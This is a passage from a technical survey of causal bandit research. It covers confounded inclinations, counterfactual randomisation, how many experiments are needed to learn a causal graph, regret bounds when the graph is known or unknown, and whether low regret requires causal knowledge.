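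Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proves a guarantee for a much broader agent, which mixes over computable programs that generate whole histories of actions and observations. The agent gives shorter programs more weight and updates the weights only on observations, not on its own actions. In some rounds the world reveals the correct action, and in others the agent has to supply it. The total divergence between the agent's actions and any computable target behaviour is then finite, and if the target is deterministic, so is the expected number of mismatches. The theorem covers only how closely the agent matches the target, which may not be worth matching. It also requires the revealed actions, so it does not cover an agent that receives only rewards.

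### When an inclination carries information

People often feel drawn to an option without knowing why. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino that exploits this. Its two slot machines sense whether a player is drunk and whether their own lights are blinking, and adjust the odds accordingly. Both factors also influence which machine the player is drawn to, though the player doesn't realise it. The four combinations of drunk or sober and blinking or not blinking are equally likely.

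| Situation | Win rate on machine 1 | Win rate on machine 2 | Player is drawn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 0.10 | 0.50 | Machine 1 |
| Sober, lights blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights off | 0.40 | 0.20 | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | Machine 1 |

Players who follow their inclination win (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 15% of the time. An inspector who assigns players to machines at random finds a win rate of 30% on each machine, the legal minimum. Players who notice which machine they are about to play and switch to the other win (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 45% of the time.

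A standard bandit algorithm ignores the player's inclination. It correctly estimates the interventional quantity as 30% for both machines, so it has no reason to prefer either. It has zero regret relative to the best single machine, but it loses 0.15 a round indefinitely relative to a player who goes against the inclination, because the interventional quantity leaves out the information in the player's inclination.

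The player can treat the inclination as evidence because the hidden situation produced it. The final choice comes after the player has noted the inclination and adds no further evidence, so self-delusion does not return.

Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. Let X be the machine the player is inclined to play and Y_a the reward from playing machine a. The player picks the a that maximises E[Y_a | X = x], where x is the current inclination. To estimate these values, the player pauses before acting, notes x, and experiments separately for each value of x. Logs of players who followed their inclination already give the expected reward for a = x. The player needs new trials only to estimate the reward for going against the inclination, and doesn't need to know the causal graph.

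In simulations of 1,000 rounds, Bareinboim and colleagues measured regret relative to a player who knows about both the lights and the drunkenness. Ordinary Thompson sampling had an average regret of about 150, consistent with a loss of 0.15 a round. Thompson sampling that also took the inclination into account had a regret of 11, and a version that started from the logs of natural play had about 1. Most of the improvement came from using the inclination, and the logs removed the need for most of the remaining exploration.

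With a second set of payoffs, machine 1 wins 40% of the time in the logs and machine 2 only 15%, but in the randomised trial machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. Going against the inclination wins 45% of the time on average, more than either machine. The three methods had regrets of about 84, 13 and 5.

Schulte and Poupart doubt that a program could be in the gambler's position. They argue that a program's interface defines its inputs, so a learner with access to those inputs can see everything that influenced the program's choice and gains no new information from its inclination. This seems right for a program that learns from everything it acts on. But one component of a software system may act on a full input while another learns from a log that omits some of it. The action the first component was about to take can then be informative to the second, as the gambler's inclination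 is.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

When a differs from x, the quantity E[Y_a | X = x] is the expected outcome of playing machine a for players who were going to choose machine x. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) argued that no experimental set-up could reproduce both the evidence and the action when they contradict each other. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a probability combining what happened with what would have happened under another action refers to two different worlds, and the notation for observations and interventions can represent only one.

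The gambler gets around this by forming an inclination and then overriding it before it takes effect. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) generalise this procedure and call it counterfactual randomisation. Ordinary randomisation replaces a person's natural decision with a random value, and everything the decision affects responds to that value. Counterfactual randomisation records the natural decision and can send a random value to some of its effects while the others still respond to the natural decision.

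In one of their examples, an automated system issues speeding tickets from camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers may react to it. Giving drivers cars of random colours would therefore mix the system's bias with any effect of colour on speed. The auditors instead edit the colour in the footage, which changes the system's input but not the drive itself.

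Experiments still can't sample some counterfactuals. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit, such as a patient or one round on a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism only once. For example, giving an antidote to a patient who has taken a drug wouldn't restore the patient's original condition. From this assumption they derive an algorithm that decides whether an experimenter with given abilities can sample a given distribution. If the experimenter can randomise every arrow in the graph separately, the test starts with a list of every variable on which the wanted outcomes depend, together with the intervention under which each is needed. The distribution can be sampled exactly when no variable appears in the list in two different versions.

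| Wanted for the same unit | Can an experiment sample it? |
|---|---|
| The natural inclination and the reward from action a | Yes |
| The rewards from two different actions | No |
| The inclination, the reward from following it, and the reward from another action | No |
| One outcome under x and a different outcome under x′ | Only if no step leading to them would have to occur in two versions |

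The gambler needs only the first row. A player who misses a shot and wonders whether a pass would have led to a goal is asking about the third row. Schulte and Poupart show that even an online learner can't in general answer such hindsight questions from conditional probabilities, and needs a causal model.

More elaborate experiments can lead to better policies. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine someone trying to stay within a daily limit on social media, on a platform that exploits hidden preferences. Following the natural inclination to use a phone or a computer succeeds on 65% of days, choosing at random succeeds on 70%, and taking the inclination into account when choosing succeeds on 75%. The user can also log in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, then decide which device to use for the rest of the evening. This strategy succeeds on 80% of days, and Raghavan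 and Bareinboim prove that no strategy based on a physically possible experiment does better in bandit problems of this form.

*Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) adds such split interventions to the agent's list of actions. In one example, a variable affects the reward both directly and through a chain of other variables, and the best value differs between the two routes. An ordinary intervention on that variable alone sends the same value along both routes and earns at most about 0.24, while sending a different value along each earns more than 0.8. An agent that could also set the last variable in the chain would do about as well in this example with ordinary interventions. The best action on the longer list is never worse than the best ordinary one, but the list can be very long, so Park and Lee use the causal graph to remove actions that are redundant or can't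 be optimal.

These experiments may take more attempts than their sample sizes indicate. The sampling algorithm in *Counterfactual Realizability* discards a unit whenever the random draw doesn't produce the wanted value. If two inputs each have two equally likely values, it keeps one unit in four. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) leaves discarded attempts out of its count of rounds. If every attempt has consequences, an agent would have to include the discarded ones in its regret.

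Counterfactual data can also help determine quantities that no experiment can sample directly. Earlier theory on what can be calculated from data allowed only observations and ordinary interventions as inputs. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) extends that theory to counterfactual samples. But the test for whether an experiment is possible and Park and Lee's method for shortening the list of actions both start from a known causal graph. An agent that doesn't know the graph can still note its inclinations and override them, but it can't tell in advance which of the more elaborate experiments would measure what it wants to know.

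## Regret when the causal graph has to be learned

An agent that doesn't know the causal graph can learn it by experimenting. If experiments don't reduce its reward, there is a definite answer to how many it needs. A bandit agent loses reward when it experiments, so it also has to decide how much of the graph is worth learning.

### How many experiments settle a graph

Observation alone usually leaves several graphs possible. In the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain C → B → A, and the fork A ← B → C, A and C are correlated but independent given B. The agent cannot distinguish these three graphs with any amount of observational data unless it assumes something about the form of the dependencies. It can distinguish them from A → B ← C, where A and C are independent but become dependent given B. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. The essential graph of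 a class shows an edge as an arrow if it has the same direction in every member, and as a plain line otherwise.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to determine every arrow in the causal graph. In each experiment, the agent randomises some of the variables and observes all of them, with enough samples to know exactly which are independent. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops, selection effects or coincidental independences.

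What the agent learns about two variables depends on how many of them it randomises:

- If it randomises one, it learns whether an arrow runs from that variable to the other. If none does, the arrow may run the other way or be absent, because randomising a variable cuts the arrows into it.
- If it randomises neither, it learns whether an arrow joins them, but not always the direction.
- If it randomises both, it learns nothing about the arrow between them.

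In the worst case, the agent therefore has to test each pair of variables twice. It can randomise each variable in turn while leaving the other alone, or randomise just one of them in one test and neither in the other.

Suppose the true graph, one of 25 possible graphs on three variables, has arrows from V2 to V1 and from both to V3. When the agent randomises V1, it finds that V1 and V2 both affect V3 and that V1 does not affect V2. It can't yet tell whether V2 affects V1. Randomising V2 shows that it does, so two experiments are enough.

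Eight variables form 28 pairs. An agent that can randomise only one variable at a time needs seven experiments in the worst case, or N − 1 in general. An experiment that randomises four variables covers more ground, since it checks 16 pairs for an arrow out of the randomised variable, compared with seven pairs for a single-variable experiment. Four experiments then suffice:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
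|---|---|
| 1 | V1, V2, V3, V4 |
| 2 | V1, V2, V5, V6 |
| 3 | V1, V3, V5, V7 |
| 4 | None |

No two variables have the same pattern of randomisation across the first three experiments, so for each pair, at least one of these experiments randomises one variable but not the other. The last experiment is necessary because the first three all randomise V1, which cuts every arrow into it. Without V1, three experiments would be enough to determine the graph of the remaining seven variables.

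Eberhardt and colleagues show that log₂N + 1 experiments, rounded down, are sufficient and in the worst case necessary to learn the causal graph of N variables when the agent can randomise any number of them at once. For 1,000 variables that is 10 experiments, compared with 999 if the agent can randomise only one variable at a time. The number falls between these extremes if the agent can randomise a few variables at once. For example, eight variables require five experiments when at most two can be randomised together. The worst case is a graph in which an arrow joins every pair of variables, and missing arrows make the task easier.

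These counts ignore sampling error, and a real experiment may take thousands of rounds. They also cover arrows that a bandit agent does not need to learn because they do not affect the reward.

### What a known graph is worth

In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on the variables of a causal graph, one of which is the reward. In each round the agent sets some variables, or none, and then observes the rest. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) introduced the problem for an agent that knows the graph but not how likely each outcome is.

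In their example, a farmer's crop depends only on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each factor is either high or low, and she can control at most one per season, which gives her six interventions. The factors vary independently and affect the crop directly, so a naturally wet season is as informative as an irrigated one:

P(yield | do(wet)) = P(yield | wet).

If she does nothing in a hot, wet, nutrient-rich season, that season therefore counts as a trial of the heat lamps, the irrigation and the fertiliser at once. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which records only the action and the reward, would learn about only one action per season.

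This sharing fails for conditions that rarely occur naturally. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues therefore observes for half the rounds and intervenes in the other half to produce the rare conditions. Its performance depends on m, the smallest number (at least 2) such that no more than m factors have a value with natural probability below 1/m. With 50 factors that all behave like fair coins, m is 2. If five of them never vary without intervention, m is 5, and if none do, m is 50.

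The bound is on simple regret, the expected shortfall of the action the agent recommends after T rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, simple regret is of order √(m/T), and no algorithm can improve on that order. An algorithm that ignores the graph has simple regret of at least order √(N/T) for N factors. With 50 factors and m = 5, using the graph therefore cuts the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy to roughly a tenth.

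Simple regret leaves out losses made while learning, so it suits a drug trial with a fixed budget followed by one lasting decision. Cumulative regret counts every round, so an agent that spent half of them only observing would usually have linear regret. *Linear Causal Bandits* (Yan and Tajer, 2024) lists a cumulative regret bound of order √(K^d × T) over T rounds for an earlier algorithm that knows the graph, where each variable has K values and at most d parents. If the reward has two parents with two values each, the agent has only four combinations to learn about, however many actions it has.

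In graphs more complex than the farmer's, observing a variable at some value can differ from setting it to that value, but one round can still provide information about several actions. If each variable in a chain copies the one before it, setting the first to 1 sets them all to 1, so a single round tests do(Xᵢ = 1) for every i. The general method of Lattimore and colleagues estimates an action's expected reward using rounds in which the agent took other actions. It weights each reward by the probability of the observed values of the reward's parents under that action, divided by their probability under the mix of actions the agent used. The agent needs to know in advance how each action affects the parents to compute these weights, so it only has to learn how the parents affect the reward.

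### Searching a tree for the cause of the reward

Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, removed the assumption that the agent knows the graph. Their agent starts with the essential graph, which it can estimate from observational data, and lacks only the directions of some edges. It can set one of n variables to one of K values each round, which gives nK actions. Exactly one variable, the reward's parent, directly affects the reward, and the agent doesn't know which one it is. If there are no hidden common causes, some setting of the parent is the best action, because every other variable can affect the reward only through it. Once the agent finds the parent, it therefore has only K actions to compare instead of nK.

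The simplest case is a directed tree, in which every variable has at most one parent and all arrows point away from a root. From observation alone, the agent can learn which variables are joined but not the direction of any arrow. To find the directions, it sets a variable X to each of its values and compares the results with rounds in which it sets nothing. If the average reward changes, the parent of the reward is X or a descendant of X. The neighbours of X whose distributions change are its children. Since no variable has two parents, every arrow beyond these children must also point away from X, so the agent learns those directions without testing them.

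The agent picks X so that no branch around it contains more than half of the remaining candidates. Lu and colleagues illustrate the search with a tree in which X7 is the parent of the reward. The agent first sets X2 and the reward stays the same, so the agent eliminates X2 and everything below it. Setting X3 changes the reward, which rules out X1, because X1 lies above X3. The agent then tests X6 and X7, the children of X3. Only X7 affects the reward, so the search ends. From then on, the agent runs UCB on the values of X7.

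If the agent instead started at the wrong end of a long chain and moved up one variable at a time, it might have to test all n. Picking central variables keeps the number of tests to the order of d × log n, where d is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. With high probability, the regret is then at most of order

K × max(1/Δ², 1/ε²) × d × (log n)² + √(KT),

leaving out some logarithmic factors. An ordinary bandit algorithm has a guarantee of order √(nKT). The bound requires two minimum effects. Along every arrow, some intervention on the parent must change the probability of some value of the child by more than ε. Some intervention on each variable that affects the reward must change the average reward by at least Δ. There must also be no hidden common causes and no coincidental independences.

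The first term doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. With 1,000 two-valued variables, no more than three neighbours each, minimum effects of 0.2 and 95% confidence, the proof allows for about 1.02 million rounds of search, each of which could increase regret by up to 1. Without constants and logarithms, the ordinary guarantee reaches that much regret only after about 500 million rounds. Both figures come from worst-case guarantees, and either algorithm may do much better in practice.

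Lu and colleagues also prove that both minimum effects are necessary. Without both a positive ε and a positive Δ, any algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(nKT), so an agent that knows the essential graph does no better than an ordinary bandit algorithm. If effects can be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of trials is enough to detect them. If setting a variable above the parent of the reward can leave the average reward unchanged, the agent may discard the branch that contains the parent.

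Elimination also requires a graph with enough arrows. Lu and colleagues extend the method to collections of trees, where the number of trees is added to d in the bound. A thousand isolated variables count as a thousand trees, so the search gets longer in proportion to n. In a further extension to some graphs with densely connected groups of variables, the agent searches for the group containing the reward's parent and runs UCB on all the variables in that group.

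### Searching without the essential graph

The search in a tree often leaves much of the graph unknown. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) prove in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* that even finding the parents can be wasteful. Still, methods that look for the parents can work without the essential graph.

*Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) presents an algorithm in which the agent picks a candidate variable at random, sets it and observes which other variables change. If the reward doesn't change, the agent discards the candidate and everything that changed with it. Otherwise, it continues the search among the variables that changed. If it finds no parent of the reward there, the candidate must be the parent.

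Suppose the candidates are X1, X2, X3 and P, where P is the true parent. The agent might first set X3. Only X2 changes, so the agent rules out both X2 and X3. It then sets X1, and both P and the reward change. Only P is left to test, and setting it changes the reward, so the agent concludes that P is the parent.

Konobeev and colleagues derive the exact expected number of variables the agent has to test:

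E[N] = Σ 1 / |(A(P) △ A(X)) ∪ {X}|, summed over all variables X.

Here A(X) contains X and every variable that affects it, directly or indirectly, and △ picks out the variables that are in exactly one of the two sets. Testing any of these variables separates X from P, so if the agent tests one of them before X, it never has to test X. Each term in the sum is the probability that X comes first in a random order. For 1,023 variables the formula gives:

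| Arrangement of the variables | Expected number tested |
|---|---|
| A line of arrows starting at P | 8.5 |
| A complete binary tree with P at the root | 136 |
| No arrows at all | 512 |
| P with 1,022 children that have no other connections | 1,023 |

The last arrangement is worse than having no arrows because setting P changes every child as well as the reward. Any of those children could be the variable that affects the reward, so the agent has to rule them out one by one. Konobeev and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted to single-variable interventions can have a lower expected number of tests. Knowing the essential graph therefore helps in a tree. An agent that already knew which variables were joined in the binary tree would have to test at most about 50 variables with the method of Lu and colleagues.

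If several variables directly affect the reward, the agent repeats the search while holding fixed the parents it has already found. Suppose P1 affects the reward both directly and through P2. The first search finds P2, because the agent always checks a candidate's descendants before settling on it. In the second search the agent holds P2 fixed, so P1 can affect the reward only directly.

Konobeev and colleagues bound the regret of this search followed by UCB. For p parents, the bound is of order

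max(1/Δ², 1/ε²) × K^(p+1) × E[N] × log(nKⁿ/δ) + Σ gap × (1 + log T / gap²),

where the sum runs over the K^p ways to set the parents, and the gap is the difference in average reward between a setting and the best one. The assumptions are similar to those of Lu and colleagues, but the minimum effects must also hold while the agent keeps some of the parents fixed. With 20 two-valued variables and three parents, UCB has to compare 8 settings, whereas there are 1,048,576 ways to set all 20 variables. In simulations on a binary tree of 20 nodes with one to three parents, searching first led to lower regret than running UCB alone.

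The search term grows faster with n than the number of tests does, because log(Kⁿ) equals n × log K. The bound holds only if the search finds the right parents. The agent can still keep its expected regret sublinear by setting the failure probability δ to 1/T, which introduces an extra log T in the search term.

### Hidden common causes

Finding the parents of the reward is enough only if no hidden variable affects both the reward and something upstream of it. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, give an example with two fair coins, X1 and a hidden U. The variable X2 is 1 if exactly one of the coins is 1, and the reward is 1 if exactly one of X2 and U is 1. The two effects of U cancel out, so the reward always equals X1. If the agent sets X1 to 1, it gets a reward of 1 every time. If it sets X2, the only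 observed parent of the reward, X2 no longer depends on U, so the effects don't cancel and the average reward is 0.5. An agent that found this parent and then ran UCB on its values would lose an average of 0.5 every round.

Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim had shown in 2018 how to use a known graph to list the sets of variables that could be worth intervening on. They called them possibly optimal minimum intervention sets. The procedure considers only the reward and the variables that affect it:

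1. Start a territory that contains only the reward.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden common cause with a member, and every variable that a member affects, until nothing more can be added.
3. Take the parents of the territory's members that lie outside the territory. They form one possibly optimal set.
4. Cut all arrows into some set of variables, including those from hidden causes, and repeat. Doing this for every choice of variables gives the complete list.

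In the coin example, the territory grows to include X2 because X2 and the reward share the hidden cause U. The territory's only outside parent is X1, so {X1} is one possibly optimal set. Cutting the arrows into X2 leaves only the reward in the territory and gives the other set, {X2}. The agent can set each variable to 0 or 1 or leave it alone, which makes nine possible interventions, but only the four that set exactly one variable remain. Without hidden common causes, the territory never grows beyond the reward, and the procedure returns the reward's parents.

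An agent that doesn't know the graph has to find some of the hidden common causes before it can make the list, and Elahi and colleagues prove which ones. If the agent misses a hidden common cause of the reward and a variable that affects it, the list always lacks at least one set it should contain. In some environments the missing set contains the only optimal action, so the agent's regret is linear. Other hidden common causes matter only in certain positions in the graph. In one of their graphs with three variables, missing a hidden common cause of V1 and V3 doesn't change the list, but missing a hidden common cause of V1 and V2 removes {V3}. If ten variables affect the reward, the agent has to check between 10 and 55 pairs for hidden common causes, depending on the graph.

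The agent tests whether two variables share a hidden common cause by holding their other parents fixed and comparing P(y | x) with P(y | do(x)), which differ only if such a cause exists. This takes a lot of data because the agent has to wait for x to occur without intervention. In their simulations, Elahi and colleagues set the smallest effects to 0.01 and the lowest probability of a value to 0.05. Before logarithmic factors, the formula for detecting hidden causes then gives 3.2 million samples per intervention, compared with 80,000 for learning which variables affect which.

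The complete algorithm finds the variables that affect the reward, maps the arrows among them, checks for the hidden causes that matter and runs UCB on the listed actions. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, its list is correct. In that case the regret is at most a discovery cost, which grows polynomially with the number of variables and doesn't depend on T, plus the usual logarithmic term for each listed action. Elahi and colleagues assume that:

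- both the effects of interventions and the differences between seeing and doing have known minimum sizes;
- every value that can occur has a minimum probability;
- the agent knows an upper limit on the number of arrows at any variable;
- each hidden cause affects exactly two observed variables;
- no independence arises by coincidence.

The list can still grow exponentially with the number of variables that affect the reward, which makes the UCB stage slow. In the simulations, which used graphs of 10 to 20 nodes and runs of roughly 100 million rounds, the list was short, discovery took up most of the time, and UCB settled quickly.

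### Linear models

Restricting how variables can depend on each other also reduces what the agent has to learn. Yan and Tajer study a model in which every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus random noise. The agent can intervene on any subset of N variables, which gives 2^N actions. Its interventions are soft, meaning they change the weights on a variable's parents instead of fixing the variable's value. If each variable has at most d parents, at most 2Nd weights determine the expected rewards of all 2^N actions.

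An agent that uses soft interventions has to learn the parents of every variable that contributes to the reward, because a variable still responds to its parents after a soft intervention. When an agent instead fixes the values of the reward's parents, nothing further upstream can affect the reward, as long as there are no hidden causes.

The agent first intervenes on each variable separately and observes which averages change, which gives it an order of causes. It then uses lasso regression, a method that sets weak weights to zero, to pick out each variable's likely parents. Finally, it estimates the weights and eliminates poor interventions in stages. If the longest causal path has L arrows, its regret with high probability is at most of order

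(κd)^(L − 1/2) × √T + d + RN,

leaving out logarithmic factors. R measures how hard it is to detect the effect of an intervention. With a known graph, the bound is d^(L − 1/2) × √T.

Not knowing the graph therefore adds d + RN to the regret bound, which doesn't grow with time, but it also multiplies the main term by κ^(L − 1/2). This is because the regression may return up to κ times as many parents as a variable has, and the agent has to estimate weights for all of them. By Yan and Tajer's definition, κ is at least 9. At L = 3 the factor is at least 9^2.5 = 243, so the guarantee for an unknown graph is much weaker than the one for a known graph, even after arbitrarily many rounds. This may reflect the proof more than the difficulty of the problem. Yan and Tajer prove their best lower bound, d^(L − 3/2) × √T, for known graphs, so it also applies to unknown ones.

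Besides linearity, the result assumes that the noise terms are bounded and independent, which excludes hidden common causes. The agent must also know an upper bound on the number of parents a variable can have. Finally, each intervention must shift the mean of every downstream variable by more than a fixed amount. Ordinary environments can violate this last condition, because one variable may affect another along two routes whose effects cancel out.

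### When the assumed structure is false

An agent that relies on a false assumption about structure can do worse than one that ignores structure. Suppose a farmer compares two ground covers and assumes that they affect the crop only through soil moisture. Cover A keeps the soil moist in 90% of seasons and cover B in 50%. The farmer doesn't know that A also shelters slugs.

| Chance of a good crop | Moist soil | Dry soil | Overall |
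|---|---|---|---|
| Cover A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Cover B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

She thinks only moisture matters, so she pools the seasons under both covers to estimate how well crops do in moist and dry soil. Moist soil looks better whatever mix of covers she has used, and A keeps the soil moist more often, so she always prefers A and loses 0.14 a season. More data make her surer of the pooled estimates but don't correct her choice. An ordinary bandit algorithm would compare the covers' overall averages and settle on B.

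She assumes that moisture is a d-separator, an observed variable that, once known, makes the action irrelevant to predicting the outcome. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, designed an algorithm for an agent that doesn't know whether the variables it observes have this property. If they do, the algorithm achieves optimal regret, which is lower than an ordinary bandit algorithm can guarantee. If they don't, its regret is significantly smaller than that of earlier causal bandit algorithms, which assume the property. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend the approach to other structural conditions.

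This protection involves a trade-off, which Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) characterise as a Pareto frontier in a later paper also titled *Causal Bandits*. An algorithm on the frontier can lower its regret guarantee for environments with the assumed structure only by accepting a higher one for environments without it, and vice versa. An agent that doesn't know which kind of environment it is in therefore has to choose how much to rely on the structure being there.

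Liu, Attias and Roy also examine the common assumption that the agent knows in advance the probability of each value of the observed variables under each action, such as the farmer's 90% and 50% chances of moist soil. They show that this knowledge is necessary in general, although an agent can manage with less in some cases.

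## Whether low regret requires causal knowledge

The parent-search algorithms of the previous section learn part of the causal graph to earn more reward, but they may not need to. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that an agent can get close to the lowest possible worst-case regret without identifying the parents of the reward, and that in some environments identifying them reduces the reward it earns. This appears to conflict with *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent with low regret across a wide enough range of environments must have learned a causal model.

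### When the best action hides the causes

Suppose an agent can set three of eight variables in each round. Every variable is 0 by default. V1, V2 and V3 are the parents of the other five, which all turn to 1 when V1, V2 and V3 are all 1. The reward has three parents among the eight variables, and it averages 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent knows all this except which three variables are the reward's parents, out of 56 possible sets.

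If the agent sets V1, V2 and V3 to 1, every variable becomes 1. This action always earns the full reward, whichever variables are the reward's parents, so the agent learns nothing about which they are. To test another set of three, the agent has to set those three to 1 instead, and it earns nothing that round unless they are the parents.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues use this construction to prove a trade-off between identification and regret. An agent that plays every action equally often can identify the parents with an error probability that falls exponentially with the number of rounds T. But if an agent's error probability falls as fast as exp(−T^α), its worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to T^α. An exponential fall corresponds to α = 1, so it requires worst-case regret that grows at least linearly with T.

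The proof compares the environment in which the parents are V1, V2 and V3 with one in which they are some other set S. The two differ only in the reward for setting S to 1, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. To keep its error probability below δ in both environments, the agent must set S to 1 at least 2 × ln(1/(4δ)) times on average, and each time adds 1 to its regret if the parents are V1, V2 and V3.

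For an error probability δ of 1%, that is about 6.4 plays for each of the 55 alternative sets, or a regret of at least 354. An agent that knows the construction could avoid this regret by setting V1, V2 and V3 to 1 from the start. For an error probability of one in a million, the minimum rises only to about 1,370. Because the regret grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, an agent that accepts an error probability of 1/T can identify the parents and still have logarithmic regret. Regret has to be linear only if the error probability must shrink exponentially in T.

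Shahverdikondori and colleagues call the construction intentionally degenerate. Suppose every variable took each of its values at least 1% of the time, whatever the values of its parents. V4 would then sometimes be 0 while the agent played the best action, and if the reward stayed high, the agent could rule out V4 as a parent without adding regret. It would get about 100 or more such observations in 10,000 rounds. The researchers expect the trade-off to be weaker in environments like this, but leave open how much weaker.

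### Earning reward without finding the parents

Even where the agent could find the reward's parents, it may not need to, because it can use a successful action without knowing which part of it worked. Shahverdikondori and colleagues consider an agent that can set up to m of n variables, each with K possible values, when the reward has p parents and there are no hidden common causes. They show that at least one optimal action sets exactly m variables. If m is at least p, every action that gives the parents their best values is optimal, whatever it does to the other variables. Optimal actions are then common enough for the agent to find one by chance.

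In the main test case, there are eight variables with three values each, the reward has one parent, and the agent sets three variables in each of 10,000 rounds. There are 56 ways to choose three variables and 27 ways to set them, so there are 1,512 possible actions. A random action includes the parent with probability 3/8 and sets it to its best value with probability 1/3, so it is optimal with probability at least 1/8. The agent draws 8 × ln √10,000 ≈ 37 actions at random and runs UCB on only those. The chance that none of them is optimal is at most (7/8)³⁷, or about 0.7%.

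In general, the agent samples K^p × C(n,p)/C(m,p) × ln √T actions, where C(n,p) is the number of ways to choose p variables from n. If that exceeds the number of actions that set m variables, it uses all of them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret is at most of order

√(T × K^p × C(n,p)/C(m,p)).

No algorithm can have worst-case regret below the order of

√(T × max((K − 1)^p × C(n,p)/C(m,p), K^p)).

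In the test case, the factor multiplying T is 8 in the upper bound and about 5.3 in the lower bound. The two bounds match up to logarithmic factors when K grows at least in proportion to p.

The lower bound comes from environments in which every variable stays at 1 unless the agent changes it, and the reward is higher only when p particular variables take p particular values. There are (K − 1)^p × C(n,p) such combinations that avoid the value 1, and the agent can test at most C(m,p) of them in a single round. The bound holds even if the agent knows every arrow among the variables other than the reward, so knowing those arrows doesn't improve the worst case. If the agent can set all n variables at once, the upper bound becomes √(K^p × T), which is of the same order as the guarantee for an agent that knows the reward's parents and runs UCB on their K^p settings.

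The shortcut fails if the agent can set fewer variables than the reward has parents. There may then be only one optimal action, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better than UCB run on the full list of actions.

The size of the sample also depends on p, the number of parents, which the agent may not know. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that an agent that doesn't know p can't achieve the best possible order of regret for every value of p. Suppose that each variable has three values and the agent can set all the variables. If its regret with one parent is of the best possible order, √(3T), then its regret with three parents must be at least of order 15.6 × √T. An agent that knew there were three parents could achieve regret of order 5.2 × √T.

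They also give an algorithm that doesn't need p. It runs in phases, each twice as long as the previous one and with half as many newly sampled actions. After each phase, it adds a mixed action, which repeats an action drawn at random from those taken in that phase, so it can use earlier findings in later phases. When the agent can set every variable, any algorithm with lower regret than this one for some number of parents must have higher regret for another, ignoring logarithmic factors.

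In experiments on random graphs, the new methods' regret, averaged over 100 runs, was less than a twentieth of that of either UCB on all 1,512 actions or the parent search by Konobeev and colleagues. The gap was about as large when the agent could set six variables at a time. There are then 20,412 actions, so UCB can't try each of them once in 10,000 rounds. The reward had only one parent in these tests, which favours the parent search because that method has to repeat its search for each parent. In tests with more parents, the parent search had such high regret that Shahverdikondori and colleagues left it out.

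Random sampling alone probably doesn't explain an improvement of this size, since the worst-case guarantee for 37 actions is only about 6.4 times lower than the one for 1,512. The experiments used modified versions of both algorithms. The version that is given the number of parents also counted each reward as a sample for every other action whose settings matched the values observed in that round. This treats a value that a variable took on its own as if the agent had set it. Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut can lead to high regret in some environments, although it helped on average in their experiments. The version that isn't given the number of parents reused its samples in later phases and, after the first phase, picked the actions with the highest averages so far instead of random ones.

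Ten thousand rounds is also a short run for a parent search. If effects have a known minimum size, the agent needs to search only once, and it then has three actions to compare instead of 37. Over a long enough run, searching could therefore lead to lower regret than comparing all 37 from the start.

An agent that samples actions at random still relies on causal assumptions, most importantly that there are no hidden common causes. In the coin example from the previous section, where X2 and the reward share a hidden cause, setting only X1 to 1 earns 1 every time, but setting X2 as well lowers the average to 0.5. An agent that considered only actions that set two variables would never find the best action and would earn 0.5 less per round on average.

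### Low regret after a change

After 10,000 rounds, the agent in the test case might settle on an action that sets V2 to 1, V5 to 3 and V7 to 2, where V5 is the parent of the reward. If V2 and V7 then get stuck at other values, setting V5 to 3 still earns the full reward. But if the agent kept only an average reward for each of its 37 actions, it can't tell whether to stay with this action or switch. It could find out by trying, but would lose some reward in the process. To choose well the first time, it needs to know that only V5 directly affects the reward.

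Richens and Everitt study agents that observe some of the variables in their environment, make one decision and receive a utility. The environment then changes, and the agent learns what changed but must choose well without practice under the new conditions. The changes are local interventions, which alter one or more variables, each by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. For example, an intervention may fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it or swap yes and no. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these interventions and with the loss of some of its inputs.

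The theorem assumes that:

- the decision affects the utility directly, and not by changing other variables that affect it;
- no single policy is best for every distribution of the variables;
- the variables include all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them all;
- whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the utility function and can see what the agent would decide after any change.

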